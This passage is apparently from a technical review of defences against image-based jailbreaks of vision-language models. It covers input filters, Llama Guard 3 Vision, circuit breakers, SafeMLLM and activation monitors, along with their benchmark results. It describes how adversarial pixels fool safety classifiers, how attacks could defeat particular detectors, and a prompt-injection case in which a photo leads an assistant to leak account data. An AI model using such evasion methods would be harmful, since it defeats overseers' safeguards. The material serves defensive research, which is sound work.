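Suppose the model refuses two copies of a harmful request and complies with the third. If the two refusals have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to the third answer, the rescaled list is (0.45, 0.41, 0.14) for the first refusal and (0.19, 0.19, 0.62) for the third answer. The divergence between these lists is about 0.5, far above the threshold. If all three answers had a similarity of 0.9 to each other, the divergence would be about 0.004. When the model refuses every copy, the answers agree and the divergence is low, so JailGuard has a separate rule that flags this case.

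JailGuard classified 82.9 per cent of image inputs correctly in its developers' tests. Its performance depends heavily on the protected model, because altering the image has to restore the refusals that the attack suppressed. Xu and colleagues found that it detected 94 per cent of attacks on GPT-4V but only 32 per cent on InstructBLIP, a model with weaker safety training. Answering with JailGuard also took eight to nine times as long as answering without a filter (53 seconds instead of 6 on LLaVA-1.5). An image hijack that survives the alterations could defeat the method altogether, because if every copy makes the model write the same malicious link, the divergence between the answers is zero.

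*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) checks whether a picture matches the model's description of it. The protected model describes the picture, a text-to-image model draws a new one from the description, and an image encoder converts both pictures into vectors. If an attack has made the model call a dog a bus, the new picture will show a bus and the two vectors will have a low similarity. The detector was right between 86 and 99 per cent of the time for one family of attacks on three captioning models, and between 73 and 85 per cent of the time for a different attack on LLaVA.

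MirrorCheck and JailGuard aren't pure input filters, since the protected model has to process the image first. But they need only the model's answers, so they too work on closed models. MirrorCheck can choose its text-to-image model and encoders at random and add a little noise to the encoders' weights each time, so an attacker has no fixed detector to optimise against. It is suited to detecting attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture, but it may miss a jailbreak or hijack that leaves the description accurate while changing what the model does next.

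*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested all three methods on six jailbreak attacks and three models. Each method's average AUROC on each model was between 0.44 and 0.60, close to chance and well below the best detectors that read activations. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because four of the attacks don't tune pixels and CIDER was never meant to catch those. Liang and colleagues were also promoting their own detector. However, CIDER scored only 0.30 on LLaVA even against Qi and colleagues' attack, which CIDER's own developers had used to test it. A score that low means CIDER usually rated benign inputs as more suspicious than attacks, which would fit the problem with its threshold.

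### A classifier that reads the image

A trained safety classifier evaluates content, so it doesn't rely on attacks being fragile. Meta made Llama Guard 3 Vision by further training Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model, to label conversations as safe or unsafe in 13 categories such as violent crime and self-harm. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to use the model. In prompt classification, it classifies the user's text and image before the protected model answers. In response classification, it also receives the answer and classifies that, so this report calls it an output classifier.

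On ordinary inputs, the classifier caught 62 per cent of harmful prompts and flagged 5.2 per cent of benign ones. It caught 92 per cent of harmful responses and flagged 1.6 per cent of benign ones. Prompts are harder to classify because their meaning can be unclear. If someone sends a picture of several objects and asks how to buy "this", whether the request is harmful depends on which object they mean. The false alarms would also be a burden in live use, where most prompts are presumably benign.

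Chi and colleagues then attacked their own classifier with 100 harmful conversations that each included an image. They used projected gradient descent to change the pixels so that the classifier would label the conversation safe. The table gives the percentage of conversations that it labeled safe.

| Perturbation budget | Judging the prompt | Judging the response |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21 | 6 |
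| ε = 8/255 | 70 | 22 |
| ε = 128/255 | 82 | 27 |
| ε = 255/255 | 82 | 27 |

When the attacker altered the image too little to spoil it, the classifier missed more than two-thirds of the harmful prompts. It was much better at detecting harmful responses, because the attacker could alter the image but not the response, which the classifier received as plain text. It still missed more than a quarter of the harmful responses when the attacker could change the pixels without limit.

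These numbers could be higher or lower than they would be in practice. Chi and colleagues gave their attacker the exact harmful response to optimise against, which a real attacker often wouldn't have. But they ran at most 100 steps, whereas Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 to make their universal images, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

Text attacks worked about as well on prompts, so this weakness is not limited to images. On a separate set of 100 conversations without images, adding an optimised string to the user's message raised the share of harmful prompts that the classifier passed as safe from 4 to 72 per cent. Chi and colleagues recommend running both kinds of classification and adding text-only safeguards. They also suggest limiting the use of images where safety is critical.

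### Same pixels, different model

Llama Guard 3 Vision is a vision-language model, so an attacker with its weights can use gradients to find pixel changes that alter its classification. Any image classifier built on a neural network has this weakness, so a defender who adds one as a filter also adds a second model that an image can fool.

Training a classifier on attacked images, known as adversarial training, makes it harder to fool, but progress has been slow. Bailey and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, the best classifier's accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255 rose only from 65.9 per cent in October 2020 to 70.7 per cent in August 2023. Qi and colleagues add that adversarial training takes too much computation for models as large as language models. It also relies on the changes to the image being small, and a user who is carrying out the attack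 themselves has no reason to keep them small.

A separate problem is that the classifier and the protected model process images differently. For example, Llama Guard 3 Vision rescales an image into four pieces of 560 by 560 pixels, while LLaVA-1.5 shrinks it to 336 by 336. The two models also have different weights.

This difference can help the defender when the user's text contains a harmful request. An image tuned to jailbreak LLaVA will probably not affect the classifier, because such images rarely transfer, so the classifier can still recognise the request. But the difference hurts the defender in the case of the hotel photograph. The classifier would correctly label the photograph's content as harmless, and more accurate training wouldn't help, because the danger lies in the image's effect on another model.

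To get a harmful request past the classifier as well, the attacker would need one image that both jailbreaks the protected model and fools the classifier. Chi and colleagues didn't test this, since their images only had to fool the classifier. Doing both is harder than doing either alone, but Schaeffer and colleagues' images, which jailbroke eight models at once, suggest that an attacker with the weights of both the model and the classifier might manage it.

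### Where filters have the advantage

The developer of a closed model may care more about harmful requests written into pictures, which generally worked better than tuned images in the tests on commercial models. A filter can extract the written request and check it like any other text.

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four text-only safety classifiers on harmful requests rendered as images. The classifiers blocked none of the requests when given the images alone, but blocked 67 to 90 per cent when the protected model first transcribed them. GuardReasoner-VL, a newer classifier that reads images itself, gained only 17 percentage points from transcription because it could already read the text.

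Transcription also led the classifiers to block more benign images. Llama Guard 3, the text-only relative of Meta's image classifier, blocked 70 percentage points more attacks and 9 points more benign requests. Another classifier, WildGuard, blocked 84 points more attacks but also 69 points more benign requests. The benign requests came from a benchmark designed to provoke needless refusals, so the increase should be smaller for ordinary traffic.

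An attacker who can try several disguises is harder to stop. The same study used eleven disguises, six that put the request in an image and five that rewrote it as text, such as computer code. The attacker succeeded on a request if any disguise worked. With Qwen2.5-VL as the protected model, the attacker succeeded on 89 per cent of requests with no filter and 66 per cent with the best single classifier. When the input was transcribed and decoded before classification, the attacker still succeeded on at least 68 per cent, because different disguises got different requests through. None of the disguises used tuned pixels, so these results don't show how well the filters stop adversarial images.

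An operator can also make a filter harder to attack by keeping its weights private. Chi and colleagues' attack needed the classifier's weights, which Meta had published. Without them, an attacker has to query the classifier repeatedly or rely on images made to fool other models. Jailbreak images transfer poorly between models, but Jia and colleagues' altered photographs often made commercial models describe the wrong picture. Even a private filter that looks for photographs of weapons could make the same kind of mistake.

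Finally, when a new attack appears, an operator can retrain a filter without changing the protected model or retesting all its other abilities. The same is true of a probe that reads activations, but a probe is fitted to one model's activations and needs retraining if the operator replaces that model. An input filter that works only from the image and text can stay in place.

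## Circuit breakers trained on text and tested on images

An input filter can recognise a harmful request or a picture of a weapon, but it may miss a photograph tuned to alter the model's activations. Circuit breakers are a defence that acts on those activations. A developer retrains the model so that its activations are disrupted when it starts to produce harmful text. The training examples are harmful texts, not attacks, so in principle the defence should work however an attacker got the model to produce such text. If that is right, a circuit breaker trained on text should also stop attacks that use images.

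### Pushing harmful activations off course

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) start with two sets of text. The first contains harmful requests and harmful answers. The second contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse well, examples of proper refusals. Such models rarely reach the internal state that goes with a harmful answer, so the first set also includes harmful answers without the requests that would trigger a refusal.

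Let h_old(x) be the original model's activations at a chosen layer when it processes text x, and h_new(x) the activations of the copy in training. For harmful text, the training minimises the rerouting loss

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_old(x), h_new(x)))

where cos is the cosine similarity. For benign text, it minimises the retain loss

L_retain = ‖h_old(x) − h_new(x)‖

which is the distance between the two vectors.

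Suppose the original activations on a harmful text are (3, 4). The copy starts out identical, so the rerouting loss is 1. If training moves the copy's activations to (4, −3), the two vectors are at right angles and the loss is zero. The max keeps the loss from going below zero, so training pushes no further. The same change on a benign text would give a retain loss of √50, or about 7.1, so the copy has to learn to change its activations on harmful texts without changing them on benign ones.

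The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_reroute + α(t/2T) L_retain

where α is a constant. Rerouting has nearly all the weight at the start, and the two terms have equal weight at the end. For text models, the researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained only small matrices added to the network. This took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

After this training, a harmful answer tends to break down into incoherent text. The new direction has no particular meaning, and the training only requires it to be unlike the old one.

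### Why a change to the model bears on monitoring

A circuit breaker changes the model's weights. Unlike a monitor, it gives no score and raises no alarm, so the operator doesn't learn that anyone tried an attack. But it also relies on the fourth premise of the argument for monitoring, that harmful behaviour has a recognisable internal state. If a circuit breaker trained without adversarial images stops one, the image must have produced activations similar enough to those in training for the learned change to affect them. A monitor might recognise those activations too.

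Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with probes on text. They trained the probes on the same data, left the model unchanged, and stopped the answer as soon as a probe flagged a token. On Mistral-7B, the average success rate over four kinds of attack and plain harmful requests was 80.6 per cent with no defence, 14.3 per cent with the better probe and 11.2 per cent with the circuit breaker. The two defences refused benign requests at about the same rate. The attacks were not designed to evade the probe, so the comparison shows only that the activations contain usable evidence when nobody is trying to hide it.

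### The test on LLaVA-NeXT

The image test used LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. The researchers left the image encoder and connector unchanged and retrained part of the language model, with the rerouting loss at layer 16. They alternated between text examples and ordinary photographs paired with harmful requests and answers, so the training was not text-only. Because none of the photographs was adversarial, the experiment tested whether the defence extends from clean images to attacked ones.

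The attacker had the model's weights and ran projected gradient descent for 1,000 steps at ε = 32/255, tuning each image so that the model was likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The researchers checked by hand how many of 133 harmful requests the model complied with. The table gives compliance rates in per cent and scores on two tests of ordinary ability, MMMU for understanding images and LLaVA-Wild for conversation about them. The "safety prompt" is an instruction to refuse harmful questions.

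| Model | Clean image | Attacked image | MMMU | LLaVA-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4 | 91.0 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| With safety prompt | 12.0 | 96.2 | 33.8 | 75.9 |
| With circuit breaker | 2.3 | 14.3 | 34.2 | 79.3 |

Under attack, the original model complied with 121 of the 133 requests and the protected model with 19. The safety prompt, which serves as a control, worked well on clean images but failed completely on attacked ones, so the attack was strong enough to defeat a defence that relies on the model refusing.

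The images still raised the number of requests the protected model complied with from 3 to 19. Compliance with requests about illegal activity rose from 8.6 to 22.9 per cent, while compliance with requests for hate speech stayed at zero.

These results are much better than those from efforts to make image classifiers robust. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is because a classifier makes one decision, whereas an attacker who wants a harmful answer has to control many steps, any of which the defence can interrupt. The argument has some force, but the image stays in the model's context throughout the answer and can influence every step. Bailey and colleagues' image hijacks, for example, controlled every character of LLaVA's output.

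A more ordinary explanation is that the attack had the wrong target. It was designed to make the model begin its answer agreeably, but the circuit breaker acts on what comes after. In a separate test on the text-only Mistral model, the researchers wrote such an opening into the answer themselves. The original model then gave harmful content 95.0 per cent of the time, and the protected one 4.9 per cent. An image could therefore produce exactly the intended opening and still fail to elicit harmful content. An attack that targeted the whole harmful answer, or the activations themselves, would be a harder test.

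Zou and colleagues also claim more for images than their experiment covers. They say that circuit breakers let a model withstand image hijacks intended to elicit harmful content, but only one of the four hijacks that Bailey and colleagues built has that aim. They acknowledge that the defence doesn't cover attacks whose output isn't harmful in itself, such as a wrong label for a picture. The hotel photograph that makes an assistant leak a bank account number is probably in this category too, because training the assistant not to write email commands would break it.

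### Images as discrete tokens

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando and colleagues (2024) test more cleanly whether a defence can carry over from text to images. They also test whether image attacks need a smooth path from pixel to answer, as the argument's second premise assumes.

The researchers attacked Chameleon, a family of Meta models that converts pictures into discrete tokens. An encoder turns a picture into 1,024 vectors, and the tokenizer replaces each one with the nearest of 8,192 stored vectors. A small change to a pixel usually doesn't change which stored vector is nearest, so the derivative is zero. Occasionally it does, and at that point the derivative doesn't exist. Ordinary gradient descent therefore gets no useful direction.

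Discrete tokens also reduce how much information an attacker can send to the language model through an image. Each token is one of 8,192 options and carries 13 bits, and a whole image carries about 13,300. That is roughly 1 per cent of the 1.2 million bits in a 224-by-224 picture, but about 30 times as many as in 32 words of text.

The researchers replaced the tokenizer with a continuous function that approximates it, which they call a tokenizer shortcut. This gave them a gradient, so they could tune pixels in the usual way. The model gave harmful information for 72.5 per cent of requests when shown the resulting images.

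That figure overstates the danger because the researchers measured it with the shortcut still in place, whereas a deployed model would use the real tokenizer. With the real tokenizer, the success rate was 47.5 per cent in one configuration and zero in another. An image tuned with an approximate gradient can therefore survive conversion into tokens, so the model under attack doesn't have to be continuous. But the attacker does need some continuous approximation to make the image, and the attack can succeed much less often against the real tokenizer.

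Image attacks also worked better than text attacks with the same objective, and took about a third of the computation despite optimising 50 times as many tokens. As in Qi and colleagues' comparison, the image attack had both a smoother search and far more input, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Some of the advantage may also come from the shortcut, which gives the attacker a freedom that the real tokenizer removes.

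### From text to images

Rando and colleagues then protected Chameleon with circuit breakers trained only on text. The defence cut the success rate of images tuned for a single request from about 70 per cent to between 0 and 3.8 per cent. Universal images succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time with the defence in place.

This is the best evidence so far that harmful text and adversarial images lead to similar internal states, because the defence was trained without images. It is also encouraging for monitoring, since monitors are usually easier to train on text, which is more plentiful. The researchers didn't count garbled answers as successful attacks, which is reasonable because an attacker can't use them, but a low success rate may therefore reflect garbled answers more than refusals.

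Chameleon may be an unusually favourable case. It represents images and text with tokens from one shared vocabulary, so images may more easily produce the internal states learned from text. In LLaVA, a connector feeds the language model image vectors that don't correspond to any word, so an image might produce a harmful answer through activations that text never causes.

Stronger attacks later broke circuit breakers on text models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack success rate of 100 per cent on a standard set of harmful requests. The low attack success rates for images are therefore best read as results against the particular attacks tested.

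### Training against simulated images

A different approach is to train the model on the kind of disturbance an image causes. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, did this with a method called SafeMLLM. It doesn't reroute activations. Instead, it alternates between attacking the model and training it to withstand the attack:

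1. Put one block of adjustable vectors before a harmful request, where an image would go, and another after it, where an attacker might add text.
2. Tune both blocks to make an agreeable opening more likely and a refusal less likely.
3. Hold the blocks fixed and train the model to refuse anyway, while also training it to answer benign questions about pictures.
4. Repeat with new requests.

Because the vectors can take any value, this simulates a tuned image without the expense of running the image encoder.

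The researchers compared SafeMLLM with two older defences that train only the language model, on text. R2D2 trains against adversarial word tokens, and CAT trains against continuous changes to the word embeddings. The researchers then reconnected each language model to its image encoder and attacked the combined model with full access to its weights. The table gives the attacks' average success rates, in per cent, over six models from the MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA families.

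| Defence | Image tuned for an agreeable opening | Image tuned on toxic text (Qi and colleagues' method) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| R2D2 (adversarial words) | 32.0 | 12.0 |
| CAT (continuous changes to embeddings) | 19.8 | 4.6 |
| SafeMLLM | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Text training clearly helped against images, but the protection was less complete than in the Chameleon test. Continuous training (CAT) did better on average than R2D2, which makes sense if images can produce activations that no sequence of words would. On the two LLaVA models, CAT cut the success rate of the first attack from 67 to 6.5 per cent, while R2D2 cut it only to 44 per cent. But R2D2 did better than CAT on both MiniGPT-4 models.

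An experiment in SafeMLLM also suggests that a block's position matters. When Yin and colleagues left out the block before the request and kept the one after it, images tuned for an agreeable opening succeeded 23 per cent of the time on the larger InstructBLIP model, compared with zero for the full method. Leaving out the same block made almost no difference on the larger LLaVA model. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence trained on text will protect a particular model's image channel, and needs to test it there.

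*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) is closer to the argument for monitoring, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It starts from the finding that benign requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks occupy distinguishable regions of a model's activations. The paper proposes that the model still recognises a harmful request when an image is added, but the image moves the activations to a state where recognition no longer triggers refusal. If s is the shift that the image causes and d is a vector of length 1 pointing towards the jailbreak state, the defence removes (s · d)d, the part of the shift that points along d, while the model is running.

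If this account is correct, the model's activations still contain evidence of harm when a jailbreak works, and a monitor could detect it. However, the defence assumes that a known direction, d, captures the dangerous part of the shift. If an attacker found another way to suppress refusal that moved the activations only slightly along d, the defence would have little to remove.

### The cost in refused requests

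A model can resist every attack by refusing everything, so a low attack success rate means little unless we also know how often the model refuses harmless requests. Zou and colleagues tested their text models on 500 non-toxic requests from real conversations with GPT-4. The circuit breaker raised the refusal rate from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent on Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent on Llama-3. Mistral trained with R2D2 refused 10.6 per cent. On a million harmless requests, the increase on Llama-3 would mean about 40,000 additional refusals.

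They did not repeat the measurement on LLaVA-NeXT. Its scores on MMMU and LLaVA-Wild hardly changed, which rules out widespread refusals of ordinary questions about pictures. These tests are less informative about harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about a photograph of prescription drugs, where a circuit breaker is most likely to trigger by mistake.

To test SafeMLLM, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate models' answers to 100 benign image questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The larger MiniGPT-4 model scored 6.81 with the full method but only 2.10 without the training on benign questions, because it refused so many of the test questions. The larger LLaVA model's score fell only from 7.45 to 7.29 without that training.

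## Detectors that read the hidden states of vision-language models

An operator can add an activation monitor to a model already in use, without the retraining that circuit breakers and SafeMLLM need. Researchers have built several monitors for vision-language models since 2025 and compared some of them with input filters.

### Scoring how close a model is to refusing

HiddenDetect, by Jiang and colleagues, involves no training. It assumes that when a safety-trained model processes a harmful request, its hidden states move towards words associated with refusal, even if an attack keeps the refusal out of the answer. The method has five steps:

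1. Collect refusal words. The researchers gave the model harmful pictures with matching questions and listed the words that came up most often in its refusals. They then checked which words each layer's hidden state favoured and added any related ones.
2. Build a refusal vector r with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry is 1 for a refusal word and 0 for anything else.
3. Take the hidden state h_l at the last position of the prompt in each layer l and multiply it by the unembedding matrix W, which the model normally uses only after its final layer to score every token.
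4. Compute the cosine similarity F_l = cos(h_l W, r).
5. Combine the values of F_l over a chosen range of layers and flag the prompt if the total passes a threshold.

Suppose the vocabulary had only five tokens, "sorry", "illegal", "the", "plum" and "blue", so that r = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). If a layer gives the tokens scores of (3, 2, 1, 1, 1), the similarity is 5/(4 × √2), or about 0.88. For a question about fruit, the scores might be (0, 1, 2, 3, 2), and the similarity would be 1/6, or about 0.17.

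The published list of 20 tokens includes "sorry" and "unfortunately", but also "illegal", "deadly" and "conspiracy", so the score measures both whether the model is about to refuse and whether it associates the prompt with danger.

To choose the layers, the researchers ran six safe and six unsafe prompts and, at each layer, subtracted the safe prompts' average F_l from the unsafe prompts' average. They used the range from the first to the last layer where this difference is larger than in the final layer. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6, these are layers 16 to 29, counting from zero. The detector's score is the area under the curve of F_l over the range. For three layers with values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, it would be 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65.

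Twelve prompts are a small basis for this choice. Also, one of the attacks in the test, FigStep, writes a harmful request into a picture as the heading of an empty numbered list, and one of the unsafe prompts follows the same template.

### Which layers carry the signal

Jiang and colleagues plotted the refusal score layer by layer for different kinds of harmful request. Direct requests had high scores throughout, with or without a matching picture. Jailbreak requests had lower scores in the early and middle layers and peaked later, and those with a generated image peaked later still. Attacks with later peaks succeeded more often.

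Their explanation is that the model has to combine the picture with the text before it can work out what the user is asking, which leaves few layers to produce a refusal. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The images also came from an ordinary image generator, so the experiment doesn't show how an image with tuned pixels would affect the timing.

Because of this delay, a monitor that reads only early layers would miss much of the signal. The final layer is a poor choice too, since the signal fades towards the end and many malicious prompts scored lower there than benign ones. On FigStep images, HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.83 with the chosen layers, 0.64 with all layers and 0.50 with every layer except the chosen ones. Waiting for the later layers doesn't let any harmful text through, because the model runs every layer before it writes its first word.

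There is also some evidence that the chosen layers help cause refusals. The researchers scaled up the weights in layers 16 to 29 by 20 per cent and gave the model harmless questions that contained alarming words. The number it refused rose from 33 to 49.

### HiddenDetect's own comparison

The group tested HiddenDetect on two sets of text prompts and two sets of images. The image attacks were FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful requests with generated pictures or pictures of text. The benign images came from MM-Vet, a test of general ability. The table gives the average AUROC over all four sets.

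| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.826 |
| GradSafe (reads gradients) | 0.798 | 0.776 | 0.721 |
| MirrorCheck | 0.762 | 0.737 | 0.687 |
| JailGuard | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4V as a judge | 0.752 | 0.727 | 0.674 |
| CIDER | 0.750 | 0.730 | 0.677 |

HiddenDetect scored highest on every set and every model, with a best result of 0.997 for LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench. However, none of these images had the tuned pixels that CIDER and MirrorCheck are designed to detect, so the comparison is weak evidence of which approach is better at catching adversarial images.

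The scores were lower where harmless and harmful inputs resembled each other. On XSTest, a text set that includes safe questions that sound dangerous, HiddenDetect scored 0.868 with LLaVA and 0.762 with Qwen-VL.

### Three designs for unfamiliar attacks

A detector trained on known attacks may fail on new ones. Three later designs are meant to avoid this, either by learning from harmful requests in general or by being tested on kinds of attack absent from training.

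Liang, Xu and colleagues used no attacks in training in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, which appeared in August 2025. In October, the same five authors posted a second paper with the same main title, the same two components and new tests. They later revised the August paper, changing "Unknown" to "Unseen" in the title, and the filter scores quoted earlier come from that revision. All of these describe one method, Learning to Detect, so they don't independently confirm each other.

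The first component is a linear probe for each layer, trained to tell ordinary harmful requests from safe ones:

C_l(h_l) = sigmoid(w_l · h_l + b_l)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The detector keeps the layers where the probe is at least 90 per cent accurate and puts their outputs into a list S. The second component is an autoencoder, a small network that compresses S and then rebuilds it as Ŝ. Liang and colleagues trained it only on safe inputs, so it should rebuild unfamiliar patterns badly. The detector's score is the squared error ‖Ŝ − S‖².

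For instance, an attack might produce probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 at three layers. If the autoencoder, which was trained on values near zero, rebuilds them as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squared error is 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.65.

The probes are essential. When the group removed them and gave the autoencoder raw activations, the average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, worse than chance. Unusual activations are evidently a poor sign of an attack unless the detector first picks out the part that relates to safety.

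These probes passed 90 per cent accuracy by the fourth layer. This need not conflict with the delay that Jiang and colleagues found, because the two methods measure different things. The probes had to separate harmful instructions from everyday questions about pictures. They could do this by topic, and information about topic may be available early. HiddenDetect measures how far that information has turned into words of refusal. It also uses the output vocabulary to read every layer, which works badly in early layers.

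*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection*, as the second design's paper begins its title, introduces representational contrastive scoring. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* trains a small network to compress the last hidden state of the prompt from 4,096 numbers to 256, in a way that pulls benign and malicious examples apart. The nearest-neighbour version then scales each compressed vector z to length 1 and computes

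s(x) = ‖z − z_benign‖ − ‖z − z_malicious‖

where z_benign and z_malicious are the 50th nearest benign and malicious training examples. If those distances are 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.5, and the positive value points to an attack. The Mahalanobis version measures the distance to whole clusters of examples instead, allowing for how widely each cluster spreads in each direction.

The subtraction is meant to separate malicious inputs from ones that are merely new. An X-ray may be far from every benign training example, but it should also be far from the malicious ones, so the two distances roughly cancel out.

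SALLIE, by Azov and colleagues, is simpler. In each layer, it finds the training examples whose hidden states are most similar to the new input's and computes the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over a range of layers. If four of the five nearest examples are malicious in one layer and two of five in the next, the average over the two layers is 0.6. SALLIE checks both text and images for jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as a web page to override those of the user or operator.

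| | Learning to Detect | Contrastive scoring | SALLIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CogVLM | LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-4B, Phi-3.5-Vision, SmolVLM2-2.2B, Gemma-4-E2B |
| Training data | 100 pairs of safe and harmful inputs for the probes, 320 safe inputs for the autoencoder | 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious inputs | About 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious inputs |
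| Image attacks absent from training | All six tested | FigStep and Qi and colleagues' images | Two sets of visual prompt injections |
| Time per input | 0.25 to 0.62 seconds | 0.03 to 0.04 seconds on top of the model's own 0.64 | 0.5 to 2 seconds for images, without the image encoder |

Most of SALLIE's delay on images comes from searching through long vectors. Azov and colleagues found that compressing the vectors cut search time on Gemma-3 from about a second to under 50 milliseconds, with almost the same accuracy. By comparison, JailGuard took 15 to 21 seconds in Liang and colleagues' tests.

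### Monitors against input filters

The most relevant comparison uses images made with Qi and colleagues' method, because that method tunes the pixels. In the table, the AUROC figures come from the October paper by Liang and colleagues. The "caught" figures come from the revised August paper and show the percentage of attacks detected at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Both sets of figures use benign inputs from MM-Vet2, a newer version of MM-Vet.

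| Detector | LLaVA: AUROC | Caught | Qwen2.5-VL: AUROC | Caught | CogVLM: AUROC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 0.30 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| JailGuard | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 5.8 |
| MirrorCheck | 0.92 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| GradSafe | 0.54 | 0 | 0.98 | 89.0 | 0.77 | 5.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.97 | 43.0 | 0.86 | 23.0 | 0.88 | 16.3 |
| Learning to Detect | >0.99 | 79.7 | >0.99 | 99.5 | >0.99 | 93.8 |

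At a threshold an operator might consider, Learning to Detect caught most of the attacks, while the three input-level methods caught almost none. On LLaVA, MirrorCheck had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught fewer than one attack in fifty at that threshold.

Averaged over all six attacks in the revised paper, Learning to Detect caught 49, 76 and 72 per cent on the three models, while the best input-level method, CIDER, caught between 2 and 8 per cent. But CIDER did better than HiddenDetect, another activation monitor, on attacks that put the harmful request in a flowchart. It caught between 12 and 41 per cent of them, and HiddenDetect caught none.

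The filters' scores are less reliable than they look. An early version of the August paper reported AUROCs of 0.88 for CIDER and 0.10 for MirrorCheck in detecting Qi and colleagues' attack on LLaVA. By October, CIDER's score had fallen to between 0.30 and 0.35, and MirrorCheck's had risen to between 0.92 and 0.93. Replacing the benign images made little difference within the October paper, so it probably doesn't explain such large changes. The group may have changed how it scored these methods, since reversing the direction of a detector's output turns an AUROC of 0.10 into 0.90.

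The contrastive-scoring paper reports its own comparison on a mixture of text and images, including Qi and colleagues' images. With LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version had an AUROC of 0.986 and the nearest-neighbour version 0.977, compared with 0.901 for HiddenDetect and 0.778 for JailGuard. With Qwen2.5-VL, JailGuard's AUROC was only 0.440, partly because Qwen already refused most requests that came with Qi and colleagues' images. Its answers therefore seldom differed, but each of these inputs still counted as a missed attack. JailGuard's rotations also caused false alarms by changing the answers to many harmless questions.

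A fairer test gives the filter the same training data as the monitor. JailDAM, an input filter that examines vectors from CLIP, is normally trained only on benign inputs, and it scored 0.789 on the mixed test. When the researchers also trained it on malicious examples, it scored 0.915, slightly above HiddenDetect and 0.07 below the Mahalanobis detector. Much of the apparent advantage of reading activations in this test therefore comes from training on both benign and malicious examples. The remaining gap is much smaller than the one between the new monitors and the older filters.

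Azov and colleagues also compared SALLIE with commercial language models used to judge the input. They measured F1, which is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed.

| Detector | F1, images only | F1, text and images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini as a judge | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Contrastive scoring (nearest neighbours), on Phi-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
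| SALLIE, on Phi-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as a judge | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| JailGuard | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.11 | 0.47 |

GPT-4.1-Mini had the best overall score, without access to the protected model's activations or training for the task. The best monitors did better than it on images. But HiddenDetect did far worse on images than JailGuard, partly because the researchers set HiddenDetect's threshold to allow almost no false alarms. JailGuard kept its default threshold and flagged 13 per cent of benign images.

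In these results, a monitor trained on suitable examples can beat older input filters by a wide margin on images, but some monitors lose to some filters, so the results don't show that monitoring activations is always better than filtering inputs. A capable general-purpose model that reads the input is also a stronger baseline than the filters in most of these papers.

### How much comes from the choice of benign images

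In nearly all these tests, the attacks and the benign images come from different datasets, so a detector may only be telling the datasets apart.

Learning to Detect tests how much the results depend on the benign images, because Liang and colleagues changed those images and kept the attacks the same. The average AUROC on each model was 0.9999 with SEED-Bench, a set of questions about pictures, and between 0.968 and 0.982 with MM-Vet2. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the share of attacks caught across the same five attack types fell from at least 99.9 per cent on every model with SEED-Bench to about 49, 72 and 72 per cent on the three models with MM-Vet2.

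One attack, MML, accounts for a large part of this. It mirrors the text of a harmful request in a picture and gives the model a scrambled list of the words. With LLaVA, every MML input had a reconstruction error between 0.44 and 0.54. No SEED-Bench image exceeded 0.24, so a threshold between the two groups separated them perfectly. But errors for the benign MM-Vet2 inputs reached 0.75. The detector caught no MML attacks at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, evidently because more than 1 per cent of the MM-Vet2 inputs scored above all of them, although its AUROC for MML was 0.96. One benign input that scored higher than an attack was a request for code to reproduce a figure.

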